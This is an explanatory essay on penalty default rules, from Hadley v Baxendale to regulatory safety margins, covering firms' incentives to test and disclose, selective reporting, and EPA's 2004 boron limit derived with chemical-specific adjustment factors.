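# Conservative regulatory defaults that evidence can displace

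## What a penalty default is

A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the party concerned does what is needed to replace it. Most default rules are meant to match what people in that position would have wanted. A penalty default is set against a party's interest so that the party will reveal or produce information to escape it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in 1989 in the economic analysis of contract law, and legal scholars have since applied it to regulation. When a regulator has no good data on a chemical, a medicine or a bank's loans, it often assumes something close to the worst and relaxes the assumption once the firm provides evidence. Firms may respond by investigating further, or they may accept the cautious rule and not investigate.

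### The miller and the carrier

Scholars usually explain the idea through an English case of 1854. *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History* (Conway-Jones, 2016) reports that Joseph and Jonah Hadley had a flour mill built in Gloucester Docks in 1850, and that the crankshaft of its steam engine broke three years later. The law report, *Hadley & Anor v Baxendale & Ors*, gives the details. The engine's makers, in Greenwich, needed the broken shaft as a pattern for a new one. The Hadleys sent a servant to Pickford & Co., a firm of carriers whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale, and the clerk said a shaft handed over by noon would reach Greenwich the next day. The Hadleys paid £2 4s. for carriage. Through neglect, the shaft arrived days late, and the mill stood idle five days longer than it should have. The Hadleys claimed £300. Pickford's paid £25 into court, and the jury awarded the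 Hadleys another £25.

In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial and set a rule for it. Baron Alderson held that a party who breaks a contract owes compensation for loss that arises "according to the usual course of things" and for loss that both sides could reasonably be supposed to have had in mind when they made the contract. The Hadleys' lost profits fit neither category. Alderson reasoned that a miller who sends away a broken shaft may well have a spare, and that in most such cases a late delivery would cost no profit. The trial judge should therefore have told the jury to leave out the lost profits.

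A sender bears his own unusual losses unless the carrier knew about them beforehand. He doesn't have to accept that result. Alderson noted that if the carrier had known about the special circumstances, the parties could have agreed on special terms for damages.

According to the law report, the Hadleys' servant did warn the clerk that the mill had stopped working and that the shaft was urgent. Alderson nevertheless found that the Hadleys had communicated only that the article was a broken mill shaft and that they were the millers. Counsel for Pickford's had argued that notice to a clerk, whose job was to enter the article and take the money, could not make carriers liable as if they had signed a special contract. Whatever the reason for Alderson's finding, the Hadleys did not benefit from having disclosed roughly what they needed to.

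### How a harsh rule can draw out information

Contracts always leave gaps, and courts have to fill them. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, points out that even a refusal to enforce incomplete contracts would be a default rule, since it would fix what the parties owe each other when they have not said. The only choice is what the default should be. Parties can contract around a default rule, but not around an immutable rule.

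The law usually fills a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have agreed on, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. For example, if the parties to a sale forget to set a price, American commercial law supplies a reasonable price at the time for delivery (Boardman, 2013, *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*). Majoritarian defaults save people the trouble of writing down what they would have wanted anyway.

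Ayres and Gertner argued that some gap-fillers make sense only as penalty defaults, which are "purposefully set at what the parties would not want". Their leading example was the Hadley rule. If the law made carriers pay for every loss, however unusual, a miller with a great deal at stake would do best to say nothing. He would pay the ordinary charge and still recover his full loss if the shaft came late. The carrier would not know which parcels needed special attention and would have to spread the cost of the occasional large loss over all its customers. Under the Hadley rule, a miller who stays silent cannot recover the unusual part of his loss, so he has a reason to speak up and ask for better terms. The carrier can then charge him more and take extra care of his shaft, while everyone else pays the ordinary price for ordinary care.

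A penalty default can also reveal information about the law itself, not only about the parties' stakes. Craswell describes a seller who knows that the law grants only a small payment for breach, and a buyer who wrongly believes the payment is large and so takes out too little insurance. If lawmakers switch the default to a large payment, the seller has to write a smaller one into the contract to avoid it, and the buyer learns the truth by reading the clause. For this to work, lawmakers have to know which side is better informed, which is not always obvious. They also have to accept that some people will forget to opt out and end up with a rule that nobody meant them to keep.

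### Caution where data are missing

A conservative default is an assumption or margin that a regulator uses to err towards safety when specific data are missing. The most familiar kind is the uncertainty factor in toxicology, a number by which toxicologists divide a dose tested in animals to get a limit for people. If rats show no ill effect at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the factor is 100, the limit for people is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. The factor of 100 is usually 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people. If good data on the chemical justified a factor of 50, the limit would double to 0.2.

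Replacing the default in this way, in whole or in part, is displacement. The displacement standard is the amount and kind of evidence that a regulator requires before the default gives way. Contract law has a close counterpart in what Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt Out*, calls "altering rules", which set out the necessary and sufficient conditions for displacing a default. Ayres argues that lawmakers should weigh both the cost of opting out and the cost of the errors that an opt-out can involve. If nobody can work out how to displace a harsh default, it is in effect a harsh fixed rule. The Hadleys could in principle escape their default, but their spoken message to the carrier's clerk did not meet the standard for doing so.

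### From contract to regulation

To satisfy the Hadley rule, the miller only had to mention that his mill was idle, which he already knew. A chemical company, by contrast, may not know how its product affects people with weak kidneys, and perhaps nobody does. A rule can be good at getting parties to disclose what they know but poor at getting them to produce new information, or the reverse.

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, drew this distinction when he extended the theory from contracts to public regulation. Ayres and John Braithwaite had suggested the extension in 1992 but, in his view, left it largely undeveloped. Unlike contract law, environmental law consists mostly of mandatory rules, because an unregulated polluter would push the costs of pollution on to others. But regulators have a limited capacity to gather and process information about the industries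 they oversee, and detailed central commands require too much of some firms and too little of others. Karkkainen proposes regulatory penalty defaults to address both problems. The law imposes harsh terms, which the regulated party can avoid by securing the regulator's approval for an alternative. Ideally the regulator approves only alternatives that protect the environment at least as well as the default would.

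American wetlands rules show the pattern. The Clean Water Act broadly prohibits discharging dredged and fill material, but an applicant can get a permit by providing evidence that no practicable alternative exists and taking all appropriate and practicable steps to reduce the harm. The regulator does not have to search for alternatives. California's Proposition 65, on exposure to toxic chemicals, and the habitat provisions of the Endangered Species Act also combine a severe rule with a way to avoid it.

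To win approval, a firm will tend to disclose what it knows. It may also have to investigate. Karkkainen thinks this is especially useful when the firm lacks the information but is best placed to produce it, a situation he calls "a common occurrence in environmental regulation". Producing new information matters more in regulation than in the contract cases because firms often do not already have what the agency needs.

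Karkkainen adds that a default can be what he calls action-forcing. If it starts on a future date, it can push someone to develop an alternative before then. In its hazardous waste law, Congress threatened landfills with severe restrictions unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote other regulations by a deadline. The agency had to act even though the restrictions would have applied to landfill operators. Its staff came to call such provisions hammers.

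When the theory is applied to regulation instead of contract, it can no longer assume that a party already has the information it might disclose, or that getting it is free. The miller knows what he would say, so he can work out whether saying it is worth the higher charge. A firm that commissions a study has to pay for it before knowing the result, which may be useless to the firm or even harm its case.

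A regulator also has more reason than a carrier to distrust what it is told. A miller who says that a delay would cost him £300 will pay more for carriage, so the carrier has little reason to suspect exaggeration. A manufacturer that reports its chemical to be safer than the default assumption gains if it is believed, so it has a motive to submit the favourable studies and withhold the others, a practice known as selective reporting. The contract theory barely addresses this problem because, in its main example, the person who discloses pays more for doing so. A regulator has to set a displacement standard that deals with selective reporting, but every requirement it adds also makes displacing the default more expensive for honest firms.

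### Do penalty defaults exist?

Eric Posner (2006) made the sharpest attack on the theory, in the same symposium as Karkkainen's article. *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". The economist Eric Maskin, in the same issue of the Florida State University Law Review, asked instead whether such rules had a theoretical rationale. Ayres (2006) replied to both in *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*, reading Posner as denying that penalty defaults exist and Maskin as denying, or seeming to deny, that they are efficient.

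Hadley itself does not settle whether its rule is a penalty default. Alderson's judgment rests on what happens "in the great multitude of cases" and on the injustice of depriving the carrier of a chance to bargain. He does not present the rule as a way to make millers disclose their potential losses. If most senders of broken shafts would lose little by a delay, a rule that excludes lost profits suits most senders and looks majoritarian. Yet the same rule can also penalize the unusual miller who would lose more, which gives him a reason to tell the carrier.

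Boardman offers a better candidate, the rule that courts read ambiguous wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. In one Texas case, the policy excluded damage from "water below the surface of the ground", and the water had come from an underground main. The insurer said that the exclusion covered water from any source. The court found the phrase ambiguous and read it in the policyholder's favour, remarking that an insurer who meant all water would have said so. Many courts see this doctrine as punitive and intend it to make insurers redraft. Boardman concludes that at least one penalty default exists, but argues that it works badly. She finds that the incentive to escape the penalty is weak when it falls on all competitors equally and buyers end up paying for it. Policyholders are also hard to inform, even when the clause is clear.

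Posner's denial is about contract doctrine and does not apply to regulation. Judges deciding private disputes may never have set out to penalise silence, but a legislature can write a harsh rule with a way out and say that it is doing so, as the landfill deadline shows. His doubt about labels still applies, because a conservative default may be cautious without anyone having designed it to force information. A toxicologist who divides by a hundred is mainly allowing for what an animal test cannot show, and would want that allowance even if no company ever ran another study. Whether the factor also gives companies a reason to run one is a question about its effects.

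The National Environmental Policy Act requires American federal agencies to write a long and costly environmental impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the environment. Karkkainen argues that this requirement has inadvertently become a penalty default, because agencies learned to avoid the statement by adding enough mitigation to their projects to bring the expected harm below "significant". This may well benefit the environment, but it lets agencies change their projects instead of producing the information the statement would have required. A harsh default pushes people to do whatever lets them avoid it, which does not always involve producing evidence.

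Boardman's objection applies almost unchanged to regulatory defaults. If a safety margin covers every maker of a class of products, and every maker can pass its cost on to customers, none of them has much reason to spend money on displacing it. An older worry about sticky defaults, which Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow took up at the symposium, also applies. When opting out is expensive, parties may keep an arrangement they do not want. A toxicity study costs much more than a spoken warning to a carrier, so a firm with small sales may keep a margin that it knows is far too wide.

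### Hiding behind the default

In a more technical objection to the reasoning in Hadley, Adler (1999) showed in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* that a party may prefer to stay silent under a penalty default even when speaking costs nothing. Each party's loss from a breach is a matter of chance, although the standard account assumes it is certain. A high-risk customer is also more likely than others to suffer an ordinary loss.

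In an invented example, one delivery in ten comes late, competing carriers charge each customer exactly the compensation they expect to pay, and the default caps compensation at £100. In the standard account, an ordinary customer loses £100 from any delay and a special customer loses £200. Under the cap, the carrier expects to pay each of them £10 on average, so it charges each £10. A special customer who keeps quiet also bears an average of £10 in losses above the cap, for a total of £20. Full cover would also cost her £20 if she told the carrier about her higher losses, so she gains nothing by keeping quiet, and telling the carrier gives it a reason to take extra care of her goods.

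Losses can also vary from one delay to the next. An ordinary customer loses £100 in one delay out of ten and nothing in the rest, while a special customer loses £100 in half of her delays and £200 in the other half. There are nine ordinary customers for every special one. Under the cap, an ordinary customer costs the carrier £1 on average and a special customer £10, so a carrier that cannot tell them apart charges everyone £1.90. A special customer who keeps quiet pays that £1.90 and bears an average of £5 in uncovered losses, for a total of £6.90. If she reveals herself, the carrier will charge her £15. Revealing herself leaves her better off only if extra care cuts that charge by more than half. Asking for better terms shows the carrier that she is a high risk even for losses within the cap, so she loses the subsidy she was getting from the other customers.

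Economists call the mix of parties who stay silent a pool. Adler noted that pools can be partial, because the subsidy shrinks as more high-risk parties join, so some may speak while others stay silent. A lawmaker would need to know a great deal about everyone's expected losses to predict the outcome. Adler also considered requiring a fixed payment for every breach, whatever the actual loss. This would lead high-risk parties to reveal themselves, but it would also tempt people to invent breaches that had done them no harm.

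Ayres and Gertner replied, as did Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell, who had built a formal model of the Hadley rule. Adler answered them in *Hadley reprise*, where he reports that both pairs accepted that a pool could form but held that it was neither inevitable nor necessarily common. He agreed "emphatically" that penalty defaults may work in a perhaps broad range of circumstances, but claimed that the range is narrower than people had thought. The dispute therefore ended as one about how often parties hide in a pool, which no one can determine from theory alone.

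This objection matters most for regulation. Adler extended his argument to parties who are unattractive because of the harm they might do to others, writing that "one likely to injure others would not freely confess this trait". A generic uncertainty factor treats all untested chemicals alike. A company that suspects its chemical is worse than the factor allows for is in the position of the special customer, since the lack of data conceals the problem. It has even more reason not to produce data under a two-way rule, where new evidence can increase a margin as well as reduce it.

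A severe default gives fewer companies a reason to avoid testing. If the safety margin is wide enough to cover nearly every chemical, few companies have a product worse than the default assumes, and most would look better after a test. A mild default protects more bad products from scrutiny and gives the makers of good ones less to gain by testing.

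## When a firm gains from testing

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to pay for a test that costs c. With probability p the result is favourable, and the firm gains G because the regulator relaxes the default. Otherwise the result is unfavourable and costs the firm H if it reaches the regulator, which happens with probability d. H might be a wider margin under a two-way rule, a lawsuit, or doubts about the firm's other products. A firm that wants the highest expected profit will test when

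pG − (1 − p)dH > c

The left side is the firm's expected gain before it pays for the test. The table uses invented values of 0.6 for p, 5 for H and 2 for c, where H and c could be in millions of pounds.

| Situation | G | d | Expected gain before the cost of the test | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh default, all results reach the regulator | 10 | 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Margin that barely binds, all results reach the regulator | 1 | 1 | 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 | No |
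| No restriction without data, all results reach the regulator | 0 | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | No |
| Harsh default, the firm can hide bad results | 10 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 | Yes |

If the margin barely restricts a firm, or there is no restriction, the expected gain from testing is negative, so the firm would refuse a test even if someone else paid for it. Firms that can hide bad results are the most eager to test, but the regulator sees only their favourable results. Of ten such firms, about six will submit a favourable study and four will stay silent, and the regulator can't tell those four from firms that never tested. The harm from this selective reporting depends on the default, because the silent firms must still keep to the margin for untested products.

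### How harsh the default has to be

Rearranging the inequality shows that a firm's potential gain, G, must exceed (c + (1 − p)dH)/p. This threshold is about 6.7 if all results reach the regulator and 3.3 if the firm can hide the bad ones.

G is how much more the product earns with the default relaxed than under it. A regulator can increase G by tightening the default, but only until the product earns nothing under it, at which point G equals the product's full earnings with the default relaxed. If those earnings are only 3, the expected gain is at most 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is less than the cost of the test. The firm will withdraw the product or never develop it, and nobody will learn whether it was safe. The same default can therefore lead to testing of a product with large sales and drive a small one off the market. The firm also gains less from a study if rivals can rely on it without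 paying.

The displacement standard matters as much as the default, because p is the chance that a result will satisfy the regulator, not the chance that the product is safe. A more demanding standard lowers p and usually raises c. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.45 in the table's first case, the expected gain drops from 4 to 1.75 and the firm no longer tests.

A harsher default can also raise p. Suppose that the harm from an untested product is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. If the regulator assumes 5, half of the possible results would help the firm, and if it assumes 9, nine in ten would help. H may shrink too, since a bad result can't take away sales that the default has already ruled out.

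### Duties to disclose and duties to test

A regulator that receives only favourable results may require firms to disclose every result. This raises d from 0 to 1 and cuts the expected gain in the example from 6 to 4. The firm still tests at a cost of 2, but at a cost of 5 it would test only without the duty. Firms with doubts about their products are the most easily deterred. Before paying for the test, a firm that gives itself a 30 per cent chance of a good result expects to gain 3 if it can hide a bad one and to lose 0.5 if it can't.

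Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". They assumed that testing costs nothing. If sellers may hide bad results, a free test can only help them, so buyers assume that everyone has tested and take silence as bad news. The silent sellers with the least bad results then do better to reveal them, which makes buyers think even worse of those who stay silent, until almost everyone has disclosed. Economists call this unravelling. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, so they treat the product as average. The seller may prefer that to the risk of a bad result.

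Tests usually cost money, and when they do, unravelling stops partway. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that each make a different product and don't know how much harm it does. Each can pay to find out, at a cost that varies between firms. Consumers can't tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding something, so firms with bad results can pass as firms that never tested. Information is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary, because it can hide bad results and would come under suspicion if it had none to show. More firms therefore test than under a duty to disclose. Some firms still test under such a duty, because knowing their product's risk lets them set a more profitable price.

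Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure reveals bad results and lets consumers judge untested products correctly, while voluntary disclosure reveals more good results because more firms look for them. They could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. Under strict liability, where a firm compensates its customers for any harm however careful it was, the two rules are equivalent. Customers no longer need to worry about the risk, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it.

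In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguished information that can raise an asset's value from mere foreknowledge, which has no social value. He concluded that people who may stay silent have too much incentive to investigate, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose. Buyers may need the freedom to keep quiet, or they won't look for useful information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that Shavell's result for sellers assumes that both sides know equally little beforehand and that the seller has all the bargaining power. In Polinsky and Shavell's later model, firms usually can't capture the full benefit of information to consumers, so they are likely to test too little under a duty to disclose.

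Bar-Gill and Porat changed the assumption about prior knowledge. In their example, the owner of a house suspects that there is water beneath it and could hire a surveyor before selling. If a survey is useful mainly because it prompts repairs, a duty to disclose has perverse effects. Owners of the worst houses avoid the survey so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones, much as Adler's high-risk customers hid among lower-risk ones. Owners of good houses pay for needless surveys to set themselves apart.

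A conservative default makes silence less attractive to a firm. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers treat a silent firm as somewhat worse than average, but a regulator can treat it as close to the worst, whatever the reason for its silence. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, reached a related result for a decision maker deciding whether to withdraw a product. The party that runs the tests benefits from being able to hide them only if the decision maker is inclined enough to keep the product on sale.

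A duty to test removes the conflict between testing and disclosure, because the firm has to pay for the test or give up the product and can't avoid bad news by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they point out that regulation of testing is limited. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. Regulators often don't know which tests are worth their cost. They need to know less under a harsh default, because a firm that finds the test too expensive can accept the margin instead.

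### When firms give up

Research on a drug or a chemical can go on for years, and a firm can stop at any point. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled a firm that pays for research on a product that may be good or bad. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows which at the start, and all results are public. The firm gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but pays nothing for the research. As results come in, their shared estimate of the chance that the product is good rises or falls. The regulator approves the product if the estimate reaches an upper threshold, and the firm gives up if it falls to a lower one.

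Suppose that approving a good product is worth 1 to the regulator and approving a bad one is worth −3. The regulator breaks even when it estimates a 75 per cent chance that the product is good. Since the firm pays for the testing, the regulator would like to be surer than that before approving. But raising the threshold for approval also raises the estimate at which the firm stops testing, because a firm that is further from approval has less reason to continue after disappointing results.

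Henry and Ottaviani conclude that a regulator able to commit to a threshold in advance should set it lower than it otherwise would. A slight reduction does the regulator very little harm through wrong approvals, and the firm continues research it would have abandoned, so both are better off. The commitment has to be credible, because a regulator that already has promising results will be tempted to ask for more. If research is expensive enough, society does better still when the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application and the regulator approves at its break-even point.

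In the model, if a product's initial prospects are poor enough, the firm will do no research, even under the most lenient threshold the regulator could accept. A regulator that takes the cost of research into account may sometimes prefer a stricter threshold, to discourage needless trials of unpromising drugs.

### When firms bluff

A firm that knows its product is bad may still test it in the hope of a lucky result. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) models a firm that knows the quality of its product and decides whether to pay for a trial, and a regulator that does not know the quality. In the paper's example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80 per cent of effective drugs and 5 per cent of ineffective ones. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a firm with an ineffective drug can expect to lose $5 million by running the trial,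 so it does not run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the same firm can expect to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

The remedy is to keep bad products from making money on average. Bates and colleagues tie the profit a regulator allows to the strength of the evidence, which they measure with an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective. If the permitted profit is the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, a company with an ineffective product can't expect to come out ahead. They prove that schemes of this kind, and no others, give the regulator the best worst-case result when it has no idea how many applicants have bad products.

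Bates and colleagues also examined simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming trials cost $50 million in total. If a drug must succeed in two independent trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts, and submitting one pays only if approval is worth about $80 billion or more. With a single, stricter trial, the threshold is $10 billion. If success in either of two trials is enough, it falls to about $1 billion, although they say this is looser than the agency's usual practice.

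A harsher default increases the reward for bluffing as well as for honest testing, so it needs a displacement standard that bad products rarely meet. With the earlier values of 10 for G and 2 for c, a firm that can hide a failure will gamble on a bad product if the chance of passing is above 20 per cent. If failures always reach the regulator and cost the firm 5, the chance has to be above 47 per cent. The duty to disclose therefore discourages firms from bluffing as well as from investigating doubtful products. When firms decline to test, the public loses little if untested products stay off the market or under a wide margin, but it may lose a great deal if firms can sell them freely.

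Henry and Ottaviani's case for leniency and the warning from Bates and colleagues rest on different assumptions about what the firm knows. A firm that knows no more than the regulator may need encouragement to continue, whereas one that knows its product is bad needs a reason to stay away.

Selective reporting makes bluffing easier, because a firm can repeat a trial and submit only the best result. A placebo with a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing at least one of two, and a 22 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. Banks face a similar temptation when their own models set their capital requirements, and there is evidence that those models understate risk. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the effects of concealing evidence and of having more of it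 to choose from. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. According to *Test Design*, sellers who decide what information to provide are likely to favour simple pass/fail tests, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for certification.

A firm can also watch its results come in and stop the trial when they look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extended the work of Bates and colleagues to applicants who can stop at any time. In one of their schemes, the regulator grants rewards in stages as the evidence reaches fixed levels. An ineffective product has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching level 10 and at most a one in fifty chance of reaching level 50. If the trial costs $10 million, the regulator could allow $50 million of profit at level 10 and another $250 million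 at level 50. Each stage is worth at most $5 million on average to a company with an ineffective product, so the company can't expect to recover more than it spent. The calculation has to include all the data from the trial, so it gives no protection against trials the regulator never hears about.

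## Boron: replacing part of a hundredfold factor with kidney data

A regulator can replace the part of a default for which it has data and keep the cautious assumption for the rest. Toxicologists have a method for this, which EPA used in 2004 to set a limit for boron. People get boron mainly from fruit and vegetables, and manufacturers use its compounds, such as borax and boric acid, in glass, insulation, fertilisers and insecticides. At high doses, boron stunts rat fetuses and damages the testes of several species.

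### Where the two tens come from

In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a hundredfold margin for chemicals in food. Later experts treated it as the product of two factors of ten, one for differences between test animals and an average healthy person, and one for differences between that person and more susceptible people. The World Health Organization's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005), a guide from the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), notes that its use of 100 follows common practice and does not necessarily mean that 100 is the ideal value.

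Partial evidence is hard to account for while each factor of ten remains a single number. Suppose a company shows that people eliminate its chemical as quickly as rats do. This answers only half of the question about species differences, because human tissue might still be more sensitive than rat tissue to the same concentration. Toxicologists therefore separate toxicokinetics, which is what the body does to the chemical, from toxicodynamics, which is what the chemical does to the tissue. In the World Health Organization's guide, toxicokinetics covers absorption, distribution and excretion, up to the chemical's delivery to the organ at risk, and toxicodynamics covers whatever happens inside that organ.

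In 1993, the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed dividing each tenfold factor into 4.0 for toxicokinetics and 2.5 for toxicodynamics. He based this on data for a limited number of chemicals, most of them medicines given to volunteers and patients. An IPCS group accepted the split for differences between species in 1994, because blood flows through the heart, liver and kidneys about four times as fast in rats as in people, relative to body weight. For differences among people, the group found too little evidence for an uneven split and used the square root of ten, about 3.16, for both parts. Renwick and a colleague later examined the kinetics of 60 chemicals and 49 chemical effects in people, and their results supported the even split.

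The default is therefore 4.0 × 2.5 × 3.16 × 3.16, which still comes to 100, so a company with no data faces the same factor as before. If it has good data on one of the four parts, a chemical-specific adjustment factor can replace that subfactor.

### How to replace a subfactor

An assessor first has to establish whether the chemical itself or something the body turns it into does the damage. If nobody knows, the default normally stays. But the World Health Organization says that if the measured difference between species would give a factor above the default, assessors should consider using the higher figure even without knowing which substance is responsible, because the default might not protect people adequately. Raising the default factor can therefore require less evidence than lowering it.

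Assessors next choose a dose measure. Some effects depend on the highest concentration the chemical reaches in the blood, others on total exposure over time, measured as the area under a graph of concentration against time. An international panel on pesticide residues judged that peak concentrations vary much less than total exposure, both between species and among people, and reduced the factor from 100 to 25 for carbamates, a group of insecticides whose effects depend on the peak. If the evidence doesn't show which measure is appropriate, the guide's default is total exposure, which is likely to give the larger factor.

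The assessor also has to check that the people in the study resemble those at risk, that their doses and route of exposure are close to real ones, and that there are enough subjects for a reliable average. As a rough test, the standard error should be below 20 per cent of the mean, which usually takes at least five people.

The factor for a difference between species is one average divided by another, but the factor for variation among people requires choosing a percentile, because somebody is always more susceptible. If the level of a chemical in the blood follows a lognormal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, a person at the 95th percentile has 1.9 times the typical level and one at the 99th has 2.6 times. Either number could replace the default of 3.16. The World Health Organization treats the choice of percentile as a policy decision that may depend on how severe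 the effect is and how good the data are. In its guide, it asks scientists to calculate several percentiles and show any susceptible group separately, so that the officials who manage the risk can choose.

The last step is to multiply the new factor by the remaining defaults and check the chemical's other effects. Suppose liver damage sets the limit for a chemical. The safe animal dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and dividing it by a factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.10. New data halve the factor for liver damage, which would raise the limit to 0.20. But a different breakdown product harms the kidneys, and the new data don't apply to that product. The safe animal dose for kidney damage is 15, which is still divided by 100, so kidney damage now sets the limit at 0.15.

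### Boron in rats and pregnant women

EPA's earlier limit for boron, from 1989, was 0.09 milligrams per kilogram a day. EPA calculated it by taking a dose that caused no clear harm in dogs, 8.8 milligrams, and dividing it by 100. The dog study was weak because it had only four dogs of each sex at each dose, and three of the four control dogs that the researchers examined had damaged testes.

EPA's *Toxicological Review of Boron and Compounds* (2004) relied instead on two experiments in which pregnant rats were fed boric acid and their fetuses were weighed. Researchers combined the results and estimated the dose that would reduce average fetal weight by 5 per cent. EPA took the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on that dose, 10.3 milligrams of boron per kilogram a day, as its starting point.

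Boron is an unusually easy chemical for this purpose. The gut absorbs nearly all of it, the body does not break it down, and almost all of it leaves in the urine. If someone takes in a steady amount, the concentration in the blood depends mostly on clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys free of boron each minute. The steady concentration is

C = D × f × W / Cl

where D is the daily dose per kilogram, f the fraction absorbed, W body weight and Cl clearance, in consistent units. Boron passes freely between mother and fetus, so EPA used the mother's blood level to represent the level in the fetus.

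The factor for toxicokinetics between species is the rat's dose divided by the woman's dose when both have the same concentration in their blood. Setting the two concentrations equal gives

(Cl of rat / Cl of woman) × (f of woman / f of rat) × (W of woman / W of rat)

EPA's *Boron and Compounds*, the official summary of the assessment, lists the inputs. Pregnant rats cleared boron at 1.00 millilitre a minute and weighed 0.303 kilograms on average. Pregnant women cleared it at 66.1 millilitres a minute and weighed 67.6 kilograms. Women absorb about 92 per cent of the boron they swallow and rats 95 per cent. The calculation is (1.00/66.1) × (0.92/0.95) × (67.6/0.303), or about 3.3. A woman's kidneys clear less boron per kilogram of body weight than a rat's, so the same dose per kilogram gives her a higher blood concentration.

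EPA suspected that the clearance figure of 66.1 millilitres a minute was too low, because other evidence suggested 86 to 99 at doses near the limit. Those figures would have lowered the factor from 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5. The agency judged this evidence too weak to justify an adjustment and kept 3.3, which it regarded as somewhat protective. It also chose not to add anything for the remaining uncertainty in that number.

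### How much pregnant women differ

To replace the toxicokinetic part of the second factor of ten, EPA needed to know how far below average boron clearance falls in women who clear it slowly. It had measurements from 16 pregnant women, but the researchers had not controlled how much boron the women ate, and the standard deviation was 49 per cent of the mean. EPA's formula divides the mean by the mean minus three standard deviations, which is negative with a spread that wide. Subtracting only two would still have given a factor of 50. The agency attributed the wide spread to experimental noise, because the standard deviation was only 9 per cent of the mean in an earlier study of men given boric acid by infusion.

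EPA used the glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter plasma, which largely determines how fast boron leaves the body. Doctors had measured this rate in pregnant women for reasons unrelated to boron. In a study of 25 women, the mean was 150.5 millilitres a minute and the standard deviation was 17.6. Dividing the mean by the value three standard deviations below it, 97.7, gives 1.54. Two smaller studies gave 1.97 and 2.29. The average of the three is 1.93, which EPA rounded up to 2.0 because filtration is only a stand-in for boron clearance.

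With two standard deviations instead of three, the same three studies would have given a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.0, and the total for boron would have been 48. Michael Dourson and colleagues had used two in 1998, when they first applied filtration data to boron. EPA considered that too few because of pre-eclampsia, a condition with high blood pressure and reduced kidney function that affects 3 to 5 per cent of pregnant women. In one of the studies, healthy women late in pregnancy had a mean filtration rate of 195 and women with pre-eclampsia had a mean of 128. Two standard deviations below the healthy mean is 131, so even an average woman with the condition would fall outside the protected range. Three standard deviations below is 99, which is low enough to include her.

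An earlier draft had protected women down to the 0.1th percentile, and two of the four reviewers strongly objected that this extreme lay well outside the data. They also thought it too cautious to assume that the same woman would have both slow clearance and very sensitive tissue. One recalled that the IPCS experts had considered it reasonable to cover 95 to 99 per cent of the population. EPA changed the formula, but the final version was hardly less demanding, because three standard deviations in a normal distribution leaves out only about one person in 740.

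### From 100 to 66

Nobody had useful data on whether human tissue is more or less sensitive to boron than rat tissue, or on how much that sensitivity varies between people. Both toxicodynamic subfactors therefore stayed at their default values.

| Subfactor | IPCS default | EPA default | EPA value for boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between species, toxicokinetics | 4.0 | 3.16 | 3.3 |
| Between species, toxicodynamics | 2.5 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
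| Among people, toxicokinetics | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.0 |
| Among people, toxicodynamics | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 66 |

Dividing 10.3 by 66 gives 0.156 milligrams per kilogram a day, which EPA rounded to 0.2. The default factor of 100 would have given 0.103, or 0.1 after rounding. The data justified raising the limit by only about half, but because of rounding the published limit is twice what the default would have produced. A limit of exactly 0.2 corresponds to a factor of about 52.

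The rule lets data widen or narrow the margin, and the first row of the table shows that the direction can depend on how a committee divided a factor of ten years earlier. EPA had split each factor of ten evenly, so its default for toxicokinetic differences between species was 3.16, and the measured value of 3.3 widened the margin slightly. Under the IPCS division the default was 4.0, so the same measurement would have narrowed the margin.

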